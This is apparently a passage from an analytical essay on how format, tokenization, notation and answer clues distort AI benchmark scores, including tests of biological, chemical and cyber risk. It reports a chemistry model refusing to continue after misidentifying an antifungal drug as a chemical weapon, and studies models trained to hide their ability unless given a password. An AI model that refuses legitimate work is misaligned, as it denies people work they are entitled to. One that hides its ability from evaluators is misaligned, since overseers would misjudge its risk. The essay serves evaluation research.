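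There are good replies in defense of Apple's Tower of Hanoi results. The models were already failing at ten disks, where a full solution takes about 10,000 tokens at roughly ten tokens per move, well below Apple's limit of 64,000. The limit would rule out a full list of moves only from about 13 disks. The models also used fewer reasoning tokens as the puzzles approached the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help, which suggests that they had trouble carrying out the steps. Writing a program avoids that difficulty, and a correct program may come from memory because programs for this puzzle are common in textbooks.

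Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Models solved River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed, so the reported failure came from the test. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still struggled at around eight disks, even when they could give the moves in stages. Eight disks take only 255 moves to solve, so the length of the answer cannot fully explain the difficulty.

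## Familiar spellings and answer clues that raise scores

The form of a question can also inflate a model's score. A puzzle meant to use an unfamiliar language may use one the model already knows, and the options in a multiple-choice question may reveal the answer. The layout changes in the previous section, such as a different bracket or separator, contain no hint about the answer.

### New spellings for old puzzles

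In a linguistics olympiad, school students get a few sentences in a language they have probably never seen, with translations, and have to work out the grammar and translate new sentences. The puzzles are attractive as tests of reasoning because they require no knowledge of the language, but a model may have learned the language from its training text. GPT-5 can already translate Welsh, so a correct answer to a Welsh puzzle is poor evidence that it worked out any rules.

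Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this advantage in *LingOly-TOO*. In 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, they swapped letters throughout the foreign text and replaced each language's name with "Language X". Each letter always changes in the same way, which preserves the grammar.

Arbitrary swaps would spoil some of the puzzles, as a Turkish example shows. The suffix meaning "without" has four forms, and the last vowel before it determines which one to use:

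| Last vowel | Suffix | Example |
|---|---|---|
| e or i | -siz | ev (house), evsiz (homeless) |
| o or u | -suz | tuz (salt), tuzsuz (unsalted) |
| ö or ü | -süz | süt (milk), sütsüz (without milk) |
| a or ı | -sız | para (money), parasız (penniless) |

Speakers form the two vowels in each row with similar positions of the tongue and lips, so the suffix sounds natural after them. A swap has to keep these pairs together. Exchanging the pair e, i with o, u turns *evsiz* into *ovsuz* and *tuzsuz* into *tizsiz*, and the suffix still matches the vowel before it. Exchanging only e and o would leave *tuzsuz* unchanged but produce *ovsiz*, which breaks the natural pattern.

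Khouja and colleagues wrote rules like this by hand for every problem. They treated combinations such as "sh" as single letters and left people's names and any helpful loanwords unchanged. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that the same steps led to the solution. The 1,005 original sub-questions grew to 6,995, with up to six new spellings per problem.

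Only exact answers counted. The top score was about 0.59 out of 1 with the original spellings and 0.48, by GPT-5, with the new ones. GPT-5's score fell to 0.29 when only its worst result across spellings counted for each question, but taking the lowest of several results would reduce any model's score somewhat, even if spelling made no difference.

The losses were often largest for widely spoken languages. Scores fell by 0.59 on a Japanese problem and by 0.57 on an Italian one. Among the harder problems, the loss grew with the number of speakers.

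### Points earned without the puzzle

Some of the points that models lost under the new spellings had come from knowledge of the languages. Khouja and colleagues removed the example sentences so that no model could solve the problems by reasoning, and GPT-4o still scored 0.08 with the original spellings, against 0.02 with the new ones. Excluding easily guessed answers, such as digits, single letters and yes or no, its scores were 0.07 and 0.01. In one case it correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh without being given any Welsh. Llama 3.3 70B gained much less from the original spellings, scoring 0.05 with them and 0.03 with the new ones.

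Memorised answers could also explain the higher scores with familiar spellings, because the olympiad publishes its old problems online. Khouja and colleagues tested four models on five problems from the 2025 competition before the olympiad published them, so the models could not have memorised the answers. All four still did worse with the new spellings, and their average score fell from 0.19 to 0.13. Five problems are too few to measure the size of the effect well.

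### Lost knowledge or harder reading

Swapping letters also creates rare strings, which a tokenizer tends to cut into more tokens, and less familiar ones. The fall in the score may therefore combine two effects:

loss = knowledge the model can no longer use + extra difficulty of reading the new spelling.

Tokenization may also explain the larger losses for widely spoken languages. The tokenizer has probably learned more of their words, so a new spelling disrupts their tokens more.

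Khouja and colleagues ran a trial with people to see whether the new spellings made the problems harder in themselves. They recruited 172 people with degrees who spoke only English. Each participant got one of six fairly easy problems, and half saw the original spelling while half saw a new one. The average score was 21.7 per cent with the original spelling and 16.0 per cent with a new one, a drop of about a quarter.

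These participants did not know the languages, so the new spellings could not take away that advantage, although English may have helped a little with the original spellings. An Umbrian problem, for example, included the Latin *populum*, which resembles "population". Most of the loss probably came from unfamiliar-looking words, and participants with the new spellings also tended to give up sooner. The evidence is thin. The probability of such a difference arising by chance was 4 per cent in one statistical test and 6 per cent in another, and only half of the participants did better than guessing. Scores fell by nearly 16 points on a Kabyle problem but rose by almost 5 on a Warlpiri problem.

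The paper reports the models' average loss on the same six problems as 8.6 points in its main text and 12.8 in an appendix. It describes reasoning models' loss as similar to people's. If so, unfamiliarity alone could explain much of the reasoning models' loss. But people read letters, so their results can't show how much odd tokens affect a model's performance.

The paper does include a direct test of tokenization, on one model. Aya 23 35B, an open model trained on 23 languages, received the foreign text in its usual tokens, with dashes between the letters, or with one token per letter. These are the percentages of correct answers:

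| | Usual tokens | Dashes | One token per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original spelling | 8.7 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| New spelling | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Loss | 3.7 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Neither change improved the scores, and Khouja and colleagues conclude that tokenization alone does not explain the loss. But the experiments with forced splits showed that the lack of a gain is weak evidence, because the model is unfamiliar with text split into single letters.

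The bottom row is more informative. With one token per letter, the tokenizer splits both spellings equally finely, and the loss is only half as large as usual. With dashes, it almost disappears. Awkward tokens may therefore have caused at least half of the usual loss. But a model also has more trouble recognising a Welsh word letter by letter, so the new split may have reduced the loss by removing some of the useful knowledge. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, and Aya's scores were so low that small differences between them mean little.

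Other work suggests that models do have difficulty reading some strings. *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (2023) replaced the names of relations in logic puzzles with random strings such as "ckxovsaq". ChatGPT reasoned better with labels such as "r1", which are equally meaningless but easier to read. Nonsense labels that were single tokens also caused problems because ChatGPT often treated them as typos, so the number of tokens is only part of the problem.

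In *UNVEILING*, Choudhary, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025) found that better models solved more olympiad puzzles when the text marked the boundaries between the meaningful parts of words, as in "help-less-ness". This fits the idea that tokenizers split unfamiliar words in unhelpful places. However, finding those boundaries is part of the puzzle, so the marks also revealed some of the solution.

### Controls that could separate the two

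One way to separate the effect of token count from that of lost knowledge is to reanalyze the existing puzzles. Every new spelling of a problem removes roughly the same knowledge, but some spellings produce more tokens than others. If models do worse on the spellings with more tokens, lost knowledge can't explain that difference. Khouja and colleagues found that scores varied between spellings of the same problem, and that a few new spellings raised them.

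A stronger control would use invented languages, which no model can know. A researcher would write each puzzle in two spellings, one that splits into about as many tokens as a real language and one that splits as badly as the respelled text. Any drop in score from the first spelling to the second would come from reading difficulty. If models lost 4 points on the invented languages and 11 points on real ones, about 7 of the 11 would be due to models no longer being able to use what they know about the real languages.

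Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, kept the tokens comparable in a different kind of task by replacing whole tokens with others of similar frequency, so that "school" might become "apple". In one condition, each token always had the same replacement, which a model could learn from the examples in the prompt. In the other, the replacement changed at random each time. Llama 3.1 8B correctly classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative 72.3 per cent of the time with the fixed code and 64.7 per cent with the random one. The text was equally strange in both conditions, so strangeness can't explain the difference. Replacing whole tokens would destroy a puzzle about suffixes, but a researcher could still choose new spellings whose tokens are about as common as the original ones.

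### Olympiad puzzles in 2026

Newer models rely less on familiar languages. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) tested models on the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad while its problems were still secret. The five languages in the problems, including Iquito and Komnzo, have very little text online. The olympiad's jury gave Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 79.5, which would have earned a gold medal and fourth place among 255 contestants.

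Sánchez and colleagues also removed the language names and background information from the questions. None of the seven models they tested this way had a statistically significant change in overall score, but the margins of error were wide. For GPT-5.6 Sol, they ran from a loss of 16 points to a gain of 4. The models could still see the original spellings, and in a separate four-option quiz, where guessing would give 25 per cent, models picked out real words of these languages 37 to 75 per cent of the time. Respelling the problems would therefore be a stricter test.

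### Answering from the options alone

A model can score points on multiple-choice questions without knowing the rare language being tested. To check for this, researchers hide the question and show the model only the options.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. They then tested it on items it had not been trained on:

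| Benchmark | Guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% |

MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of four, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong ones. Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by a language model are easier to tell apart from the right answer. Attempts to reduce this problem can fail. GoldenSwag is a set of questions selected for this purpose from an older benchmark, HellaSwag, yet the trained model scored 93 per cent on GoldenSwag and 87 per cent on HellaSwag.

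These figures show that the answer options contain usable patterns, but a model that sees the whole question may not use them. Before its special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23 per cent on MMLU-Pro when shown the options without the question.

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options, without training them to answer that way. GPT-5 answered 55.7 per cent of a set of school science questions correctly. On SuperGPQA, three weaker models did about equally well with and without the question when they answered immediately, so their ordinary scores may depend heavily on the options. Seeing the question made a bigger difference when they reasoned first.

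The written reasoning shows that some of this success came from shallow clues. In one question, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to choose the object that would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. It correctly chose the engine, but because the engine was the only object that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini chose the bottle.

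More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or worked out what the question must have been. When they guessed the question before answering, their guess matched the real science question in 83 per cent of the cases they answered correctly and 9 per cent of those they answered wrongly. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, though these explanations passed several consistency checks.

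A model that sees only the answer options can sometimes reconstruct the question and answer it, which takes some of the knowledge being tested. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted a clue only if models found the right option but guessed a different question. This reduced the share of suspect items on TruthfulQA from 83 to 6 per cent, which suggests that options-only accuracy can greatly exaggerate the number of shallow clues.

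Answer options make a question easier even when they contain no shallow clues, because a model can check each one or eliminate the impossible ones. Chandak and colleagues compared a model's multiple-choice results on hard mathematics problems with the correctness of its written answers. Agreement was only 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 85 per cent of the disagreements, multiple choice gave the model credit for a problem it had not solved in writing. When a second model graded the written answers by comparing them with the key, its grades matched their correctness much more closely, with an agreement of 0.97.

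### Clues and memorised questions

A clue in the question can help a model that has never seen the question before, whereas memorisation helps only if the question was in the model's training data. A high score on a test that shows only the answer options could come from either, because a model may recognise a memorised question from its options.

New questions from the same writers can separate the effect of memorisation from that of answer clues. Memorised answers don't help with new questions, but a writer's habit of, for example, making the right option more precise can still help a model find the answer. Rewriting the options of an old question can remove the clue while leaving the question recognisable. Like such clues, knowledge of a language also helps with new puzzles, which is why models still lost points when Khouja and colleagues respelled unpublished problems.

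BenchMarker searched the web for questions from 12 benchmarks, since models might have memorised those that appear online, and separately checked the questions for answer clues. It found 45 per cent of MMLU questions online and clues in 12 per cent. In HellaSwag, it found almost no questions online but clues in 31 per cent. Ten models averaged 85 per cent on the MMLU questions that were online and 75 per cent on the rest. The gap is consistent with memorisation, but a web page may not have been in the training data, and the questions people post online may be easier. Questions with clues were no easier on average, and removing either the online questions or those with clues left the ranking of the ten models unchanged.

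Some cases are hard to classify. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, deleted one example sentence from each of 53 olympiad puzzles, often the only one that contained a word needed for an answer. In 21 puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash had labelled a version unsolvable but scored at least as well on it as on the original. On a Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 70 to 90 per cent. It may have memorised the puzzle, learned some Cherokee in training or inferred the missing word from related forms. The deletion usually affected only a few of a puzzle's questions, so a score may also have stayed the same because Gemini had already missed those questions on the original.

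The remedies also differ, since secret or newly written questions prevent memorisation, while removing clues requires better answer options, including in multiple-choice tests of biological risk. New options can introduce errors. In one MMLU-Pro question about how much an atomic number changes, the correct answer is "zero", but GPT-4 Turbo added "does not change" as a wrong option, so a model that gets the physics right can still lose the point.

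## Surface effects in tests of dangerous capabilities

Most of the evidence on tokenization and format comes from puzzles, exam questions and arithmetic. No published study seems to have compared a model's scores on the same biology, chemistry or cyber risk questions when they are tokenized differently, as Zheng and colleagues did with ordinary benchmarks. The argument that tokenization hides dangerous abilities therefore relies on analogy with harmless scientific tasks. The evidence on inflated scores is more direct, because researchers have searched a widely used test of hazardous biology knowledge for clues to the answers.

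*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) used biology and cybersecurity questions to test models trained to forget hazardous material, sometimes replacing technical terms with everyday words to get past whatever was blocking the answer. Rewording changes both the vocabulary and the tokens, so it can't isolate the tokenizer's effect.

When a test decides whether a model needs safeguards, sensitivity to format can affect more than the model's place on a leaderboard. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a paper on how test conditions change safety scores, remarks that format sensitivity in a capability test may affect only leaderboard position, which is true of ordinary benchmarks.

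### Answer clues in WMDP-Bio

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to weapons but harmless in itself. Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions with four options each. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used WMDP-Bio to test whether removing texts about a subject from the training data keeps a model ignorant of it. They found that always choosing the longest option scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

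They then showed three open models the options without the questions. The models scored between 50 and 55 per cent, and all three chose the right answer for the same 405 questions, or 32 per cent of the test. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 14 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues set these 405 questions aside and compared the results of their own models, which had 6.9 billion parameters. These are the percentages of correct answers:

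| Training data | All questions | The 405 suspect questions | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Weaker filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

Removing the suspect questions lowered the unfiltered model's score by nearly 10 points, but shallow clues probably don't explain the whole drop. Filtering biology texts out of the training data lowered scores by 17 to 24 points on the suspect questions and only about 9 points on the rest. If the models had answered the suspect questions from clues alone, filtering should have made little difference to those scores. Some of the suspect questions were probably just easier, and a model that knows some biology can sometimes work out the question from its options. Still, the filtered models got about half of the suspect questions right, so many of them require little specialist knowledge.

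The remaining 868 questions may also contain clues, because a question stayed in the set if any of the three models got it wrong. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together. They calculated the probability of each answer separately, corrected for length, and took the highest. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on this version, compared with about 34 per cent on the cleaned multiple-choice set. The difference could come from leftover clues or from weak knowledge that is enough to rule out an option. Extra training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions raised the filtered models' scores by only about 2 points, and the unfiltered model's by about as much, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the filtered models' low scores.

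Developers still report WMDP scores as evidence about risk. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports a score of 71 per cent on the chemistry part, up from 66 for the earlier Nova Premier. The analysis in *Deep Ignorance* covers only the biology part, so it doesn't show how much of the 71 per cent reflects knowledge of chemistry.

### One molecule, several notations

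Some scientific questions contain exact strings, such as a molecule or a stretch of DNA, and a model may understand the science but misread the string. Chemists can write acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, as the systematic name "ethanoic acid" or as CC(=O)O in a notation called SMILES, which goes through the molecule atom by atom. Runcie, Imrie and Deane (2026), in *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models*, added a notation of their own, MolJSON, which lists every atom and every bond. They tested GPT-5 on ordinary molecules from a public database, with little reasoning and no tools. These are the percentages of correct answers:

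| Task | MolJSON | SMILES | Systematic name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the bonds between two given atoms | 98.5 | 92.2 | 82.7 |
| Write a molecule that meets a list of conditions | 95.3 | 64.0 | 76.3 |

GPT-5 was much better at reading SMILES than at writing it. It converted SMILES to MolJSON correctly 92.3 per cent of the time, but MolJSON to SMILES only 48.3 per cent. A test that accepted answers only in SMILES could therefore greatly underestimate how well GPT-5 understood the molecules.

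The number of tokens does not explain these differences. *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (Raja, Morris and Chai, 2026) compared nine notations on eight tasks with 16 models. With Qwen3's tokenizer, a typical molecule took 28 tokens in SMILES and 101 in SELFIES, a notation in which every string describes a valid molecule. MolJSON and CML, another notation that lists atoms and bonds, took even more. Yet those two did best when models had to distinguish similar structures, while SELFIES was the worst for counting atoms. Familiarity doesn't explain MolJSON's success either, because its inventors published it after all 16 models were released. A better explanation is that MolJSON and CML make the structure explicit, whereas a model has to reconstruct it from SMILES.

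A notation can also make a task too easy. InChI, which databases use to identify molecules, begins with the chemical formula, so it nearly states the answer to a question about the number of atoms. It was the best notation for that task, or tied for best, with 12 of the 16 models. A higher score in a new notation may therefore be partly due to the notation making the task easier. The best notation also depends on the task. Systematic names were best or tied for best with all 16 models when the task was to match a molecule to a written description.

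Specialised models can depend even more on notation. ChemDFM-R-14B, a model trained for chemistry, wrote valid molecules 97.6 per cent of the time in SMILES but never in CML, MolJSON or InChI. A tester who required one of those three would have concluded that it could not write valid molecules.

However, some failures of this kind reflect a missing ability. In *MolReps*, Deng and Morris (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on 7,680 questions about converting molecules between notations. Its rate of exact matches rose from 4 to 75 per cent on molecules it had seen in training in other notations, but stayed at 3 to 4 per cent on 20 new molecules. After training, the model wrote valid strings for the new molecules more often, but they usually described the wrong molecule. It had apparently learned facts about particular molecules without learning to convert in general. A larger model, or training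 on more than 200 molecules, might have produced a different result.

### Biological sequences

Tokenization is a more likely cause of errors with DNA and protein sequences, which are long runs of capital letters that byte-pair encoding merges into irregular chunks. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and five open models on routine bioinformatics tasks. Sequences separated by line breaks gave more than three times the alignment accuracy of continuous ones. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gain to tokenization, but their comparison lacks the controls that Singh and Strouse used for commas in numbers.

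Solved examples also made a large difference. On a task that asked for the function of RNA sequences, five examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 5 to 88 per cent. The examples may have revealed which answers were possible, or the model may have learned the task from them. On a different task, examples lowered another model's score from 37 per cent to zero.

Including a sequence can even make the result worse. In *Lost in Tokenization* (2025), GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B did best at a DNA mutation task when given only written background information, worse when the prompt also included the raw sequence, and worst with the sequence alone. The paper attributes this to the way tokenizers split DNA. The models may instead have learned too little about DNA sequences to use them, however the tokenizer splits them.

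### Answers and commands that a program cannot read

A model can also lose points after it has solved the problem. Runcie and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to convert MolJSON into a standard chemical file format and found that it often put one header line in the wrong place. Its accuracy was 22.1 per cent when ordinary software read the files and 41.2 per cent with a more forgiving program that found the atoms and bonds wherever they were. Jiang and colleagues found that simple pattern matching extracted the right sequence from only 68 per cent of replies, while a language model they had trained for the task did so from 93.5 per cent. With pattern matching, a model that answered every question correctly could have scored as low as 68 per cent.

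Cybersecurity tests give a model more chances to make a formatting error, because the model usually works as an agent. It writes a command, a program finds the command in the reply and runs it, and the model reads the result before writing the next one. Suppose the program fails to find the command in 2 per cent of replies, and each failure ends the attempt. Only 36 per cent of attempts at a 50-command task would then reach the end (0.98⁵⁰), even if every command was a good one. A program that returns an error message and lets the model try again avoids most of this loss.

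Testers can also repeat the whole task and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. This helps most with tasks well within the model's ability. Suppose formatting errors spoil half of all attempts at random. If the model would otherwise solve a task half of the time, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts falls only from 99.9 to 94 per cent. If it would otherwise solve the task one time in ten, the chance falls from 65 to 40 per cent. The loss is therefore largest for tasks the model can only just do, and these may determine whether it crosses a threshold. Repetition doesn't help if the program rejects the model's usual format every time.

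### From scores to a risk rating

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out how a developer could argue that a model is unable to cause serious cyber harm:

1. Identify the easiest ways in which the model could help an attacker.
2. Choose test tasks that stand in for the skills involved, such as "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system.
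3. Show that the model does poorly on these tasks.
4. Conclude that it would also do poorly in a real attack.

The conclusion depends on the tasks and test conditions representing real use. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to state the possible objections, or "defeaters", to each step. Surface effects are an objection to the third step, since a model may do poorly because of the format.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) is a recent example of such an argument. It concerns Code World Model (CWM), a programming model with 32 billion parameters whose weights are public. Meta compared it with three open models that anyone could already download. These are some of the cybersecurity results:

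| Test | CWM | Qwen3-Coder | Llama 4 Maverick | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP questions on cybersecurity | 63.6% | 69.0% | 70.5% | 61.4% |
| Capture-the-flag exercises solved, of 40 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 11 |
| Practice machines fully compromised, of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate steps completed on those machines | 41.0% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 41.9% |

From these and similar results in biology and chemistry, Meta concluded that CWM was within its "moderate" risk threshold and that releasing it would not add meaningfully to existing risks. This argument compares CWM with other models, so it depends on the tests measuring all four models equally well. A formatting problem that lowered only CWM's scores would make it look safer than it is. On the capture-the-flag exercises, CWM would have ranked first if it had solved two more tasks.

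Meta took several precautions against this. It published the system prompts and sampling settings, and allowed every model up to 65,536 tokens of output so that the length limit would not cut off reasoning. It tried a range of system prompts in each area and reported the best result. It also ran ordinary benchmarks on the three comparison models to check that its test environment was not lowering their scores.

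In the report's tests, CWM and Llama 4 Maverick occasionally gave badly formatted answers to multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry. Meta regarded this as an artefact of the test and had another language model extract the intended answers before scoring. In some capture-the-flag exercises, gpt-oss-120b gave general advice instead of carrying out the steps, which may partly explain why it solved none of the hardest ones.

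The results on the practice machines depend heavily on the scoring rule. All four models scored zero by the strictest measure, which hides differences in their partial skill. The share of completed steps shows some of this skill but may overstate it, because when a model failed a step, the testers gave it that step's result so that it could attempt the next one.

Meta acknowledges that its tests may underestimate what the models could do with better tools, since they had only a command line and Python. It also acknowledges that it did not retrain CWM to remove its refusals or strengthen harmful skills, although anyone who downloads the weights can do so. These gaps could well matter more than a few badly formatted answers.

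### The costs of a false "cannot" and a false "can"

A test can lead a developer to conclude that a model cannot do something dangerous when it can, or that it can when it cannot. Let p be the probability that a verdict of "cannot" is wrong. Leaving out safeguards then has an expected cost of p × C₁, where C₁ is the harm from an unprotected dangerous model. Adding them has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C₂, where C₂ is the cost of restricting a harmless one. Leaving them out is the better choice only if

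p < C₂ / (C₁ + C₂).

If a false "cannot" is ten times as harmful as a false "can", p has to be below about 9 per cent. If it is a hundred times as harmful, the limit is about 1 per cent. When a score is close to the threshold, a surface effect that would matter little on a leaderboard can easily create more doubt than that.

The ratio is probably high for the worst risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed the safety policies of 12 AI companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They argue that thresholds need safety margins because dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly, and that some harms could be irreversible, leaving little chance to learn from mistakes. All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, so outsiders can rarely tell what ratio a company has in mind. The ratio is also higher for open models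 because, as Goemans and colleagues point out, people can copy and redistribute an open model, so its developer can't effectively withdraw it.

When a test wrongly concludes that a model can do something dangerous, legitimate users bear the consequences until further tests correct the error. Raja and colleagues found a small example of excessive caution when a chemistry model misidentified an antifungal drug as a chemical weapon and refused to continue.

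Inflated scores can still do harm despite the asymmetry. In a relative argument like Meta's, answer clues that raise the older models' scores could make a more capable new model look no more dangerous than they are. The inflated scores would then contribute to a false conclusion that the new model cannot do something dangerous.

### Do capable models outgrow these effects?

One could reply that these problems mostly affect weak models and artificial test conditions. The models that could do the most harm reason at length and use tools, so they can spell out a string, convert notation with standard software or fix a failed command.

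Much of the evidence supports this. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini named about 33 per cent of a set of simple molecules from their SMILES strings at low reasoning effort and about 80 per cent at medium and high effort. GPT-6 Astra's perfect crossword results also suggest that the best models of late 2026 handle exact strings well. None of the notation studies tested models of that generation, and the main results for GPT-5 come from tests at low reasoning effort without tools. The studies therefore probably exaggerate how much notation would matter to a determined user of a current frontier model.

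The reply is weaker for long tasks, where small differences in accuracy accumulate. If a task required ten correct readings of a molecule and GPT-5's errors were independent, its accuracy on the bond-counting task would give it an 86 per cent chance of getting all ten right in MolJSON, 44 per cent in SMILES and 15 per cent with systematic names. A model that checks its work with software would do better, but only if the test provides the software. Tools also have their own formatting requirements, as the cybersecurity exercises show.

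More capable models may be better at using clues in the answer options. The three models that scored 50 to 55 per cent on WMDP-Bio when given only the answer options each had at least 32 billion parameters. They did about as well without the questions as O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model did with them.

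## How to elicit ability that a test's form may hide

A low score on a dangerous capability evaluation is good evidence of safety only if the testers tried hard to raise it. The essayist who tested GPT-3 observed that samples can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence, and a developer who wants to leave out safeguards has to argue that the model lacks the dangerous capability. To make that argument, the developer needs a standard for how hard testers should try and a way to recognise failures caused by the form of the questions.

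### How hard a tester should try

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind says testers should look for the score that a model could reach with about as much extra work as "a motivated bad actor" would do, through further training, better prompts or more computation per answer. The paper gives three reasons. First, anyone who steals a model can easily remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it. Second, better techniques may appear after release, as when researchers improved results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times, partly by adding tools and written reasoning. Third, trying to raise the score helps expose a model that someone has altered to fail the test while keeping the ability.

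By this standard, points lost to notation or formatting should not count as evidence that the model lacks ability. A person who wants a model's help with a molecule can choose the notation the model handles best and move a misplaced header line by hand.

METR (2024), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published guidelines on what to do with individual failures. Testers first work on a set of practice tasks, then run the final test on different ones. They sort the failures into three groups:

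| Group | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Refusals, truncated instructions, errors in simple formatting | Fix them, even in the final test |
| Real | Wrong reasoning about a technical concept, difficulty with unavoidable mental arithmetic | Try to fix them on the practice tasks, then let the rest stand |
| Tradeoffs | Doing arithmetic mentally when code was available | Use either treatment |

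A failure is spurious if a bug fix or a little training would remove it on nearly every kind of task. An attentive person without specialist knowledge can usually spot such failures. They also tend to recur in the same direction. In the final test, the tester may repair the fault and run the task again, or count the attempt as a success. This gives the model credit for easy improvements that the tester has not had time to make.

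Tokenization does not fit neatly into these categories. Grouping the digits from the right nearly doubled Llama's score on ten-digit sums, but its errors look like difficulty with mental arithmetic, so a tester would probably class them as real and leave them uncorrected. Classifying them correctly would have taken an experiment, because the transcripts alone would not have shown the effect of grouping. METR calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation with them.

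The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) turns similar ideas into commitments. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to use state-of-the-art methods that minimise under-elicitation, to match the elicitation abilities of relevant misusers, and to give the model the tools it is likely to have in use. They also agree to provide engineers to fix bugs and refusals that artificially lower the results. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. This is close to the estimate in METR's *autonomy evals guide*, where METR hopes that a small, experienced team could carry out the guide's procedure within a month.

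The Code also requires tests to be free of flaws that could undermine the results. Its examples of good practice include controlling for confounding variables, repeating tests under different conditions and inspecting outputs in detail. A tester who ignored a known effect of tokenization or notation would be unlikely to meet this requirement, although the examples mention neither.

One of the Code's exemptions could make form effects more harmful. A company can skip independent evaluation of a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, and part of the evidence is that the new model scores no higher on simple benchmarks. A formatting problem that lowered only the new model's scores would help the company avoid that evaluation. The Code does ask companies to allow a wide safety margin for measurement errors, and that margin would have to cover such problems.

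The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the elicitation reported for eight companies' models with the Code's requirements. The methods it lists include flexible token limits and several attempts per question. Both can recover points lost to unfinished or badly formatted answers.

### Models locked with a password

To test whether fine-tuning can recover an ability that ordinary prompts miss, researchers need models they know have such an ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built such models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained each one to answer like a strong model when the prompt contained a password and like a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the strong performance without using the password. Because they knew the score with the password,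 they could measure how much of the ability each method recovered.

The main experiments used open models with about 7 billion parameters on four tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code, and answering MMLU's exam questions. On tasks that required long answers, a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples were not much better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information and is easier to memorise. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each subject had its own password.

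In one variation, the researchers replaced the password with a difference in formatting, training models to answer well when questions and answers had one format and badly when they had another. Fine-tuning worked about as well as before, so it can bring out an ability that a model shows only in a particular format, at least when someone has hidden the ability by training.

Fine-tuning failed in several situations:

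- When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models surpassed Llama 7B but often stayed far below their hidden level, however many examples they received. Testers could face this problem if a model knows more than the experts who write the examples.
- Good examples of explained code errors still left a large gap, probably because the models could not imitate them well.
- Training on subjects outside the locked ones did little to unlock the hidden ability.
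- Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers without showing any examples, recovered most of the ability in coding and explaining errors. It did worse in mathematics, where the models imitated a 1-billion-parameter model so weak that they rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

Greenblatt and colleagues warn that naturally hidden abilities may be harder to recover. In a separate experiment with much smaller models, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples as those locked afterwards. Tokenization can also keep a model from learning a skill at all, as with the model that Sims and colleagues trained only on canonical splits, and a few examples are unlikely to elicit a skill that a model never learned.

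### Form effects and deliberate underperformance

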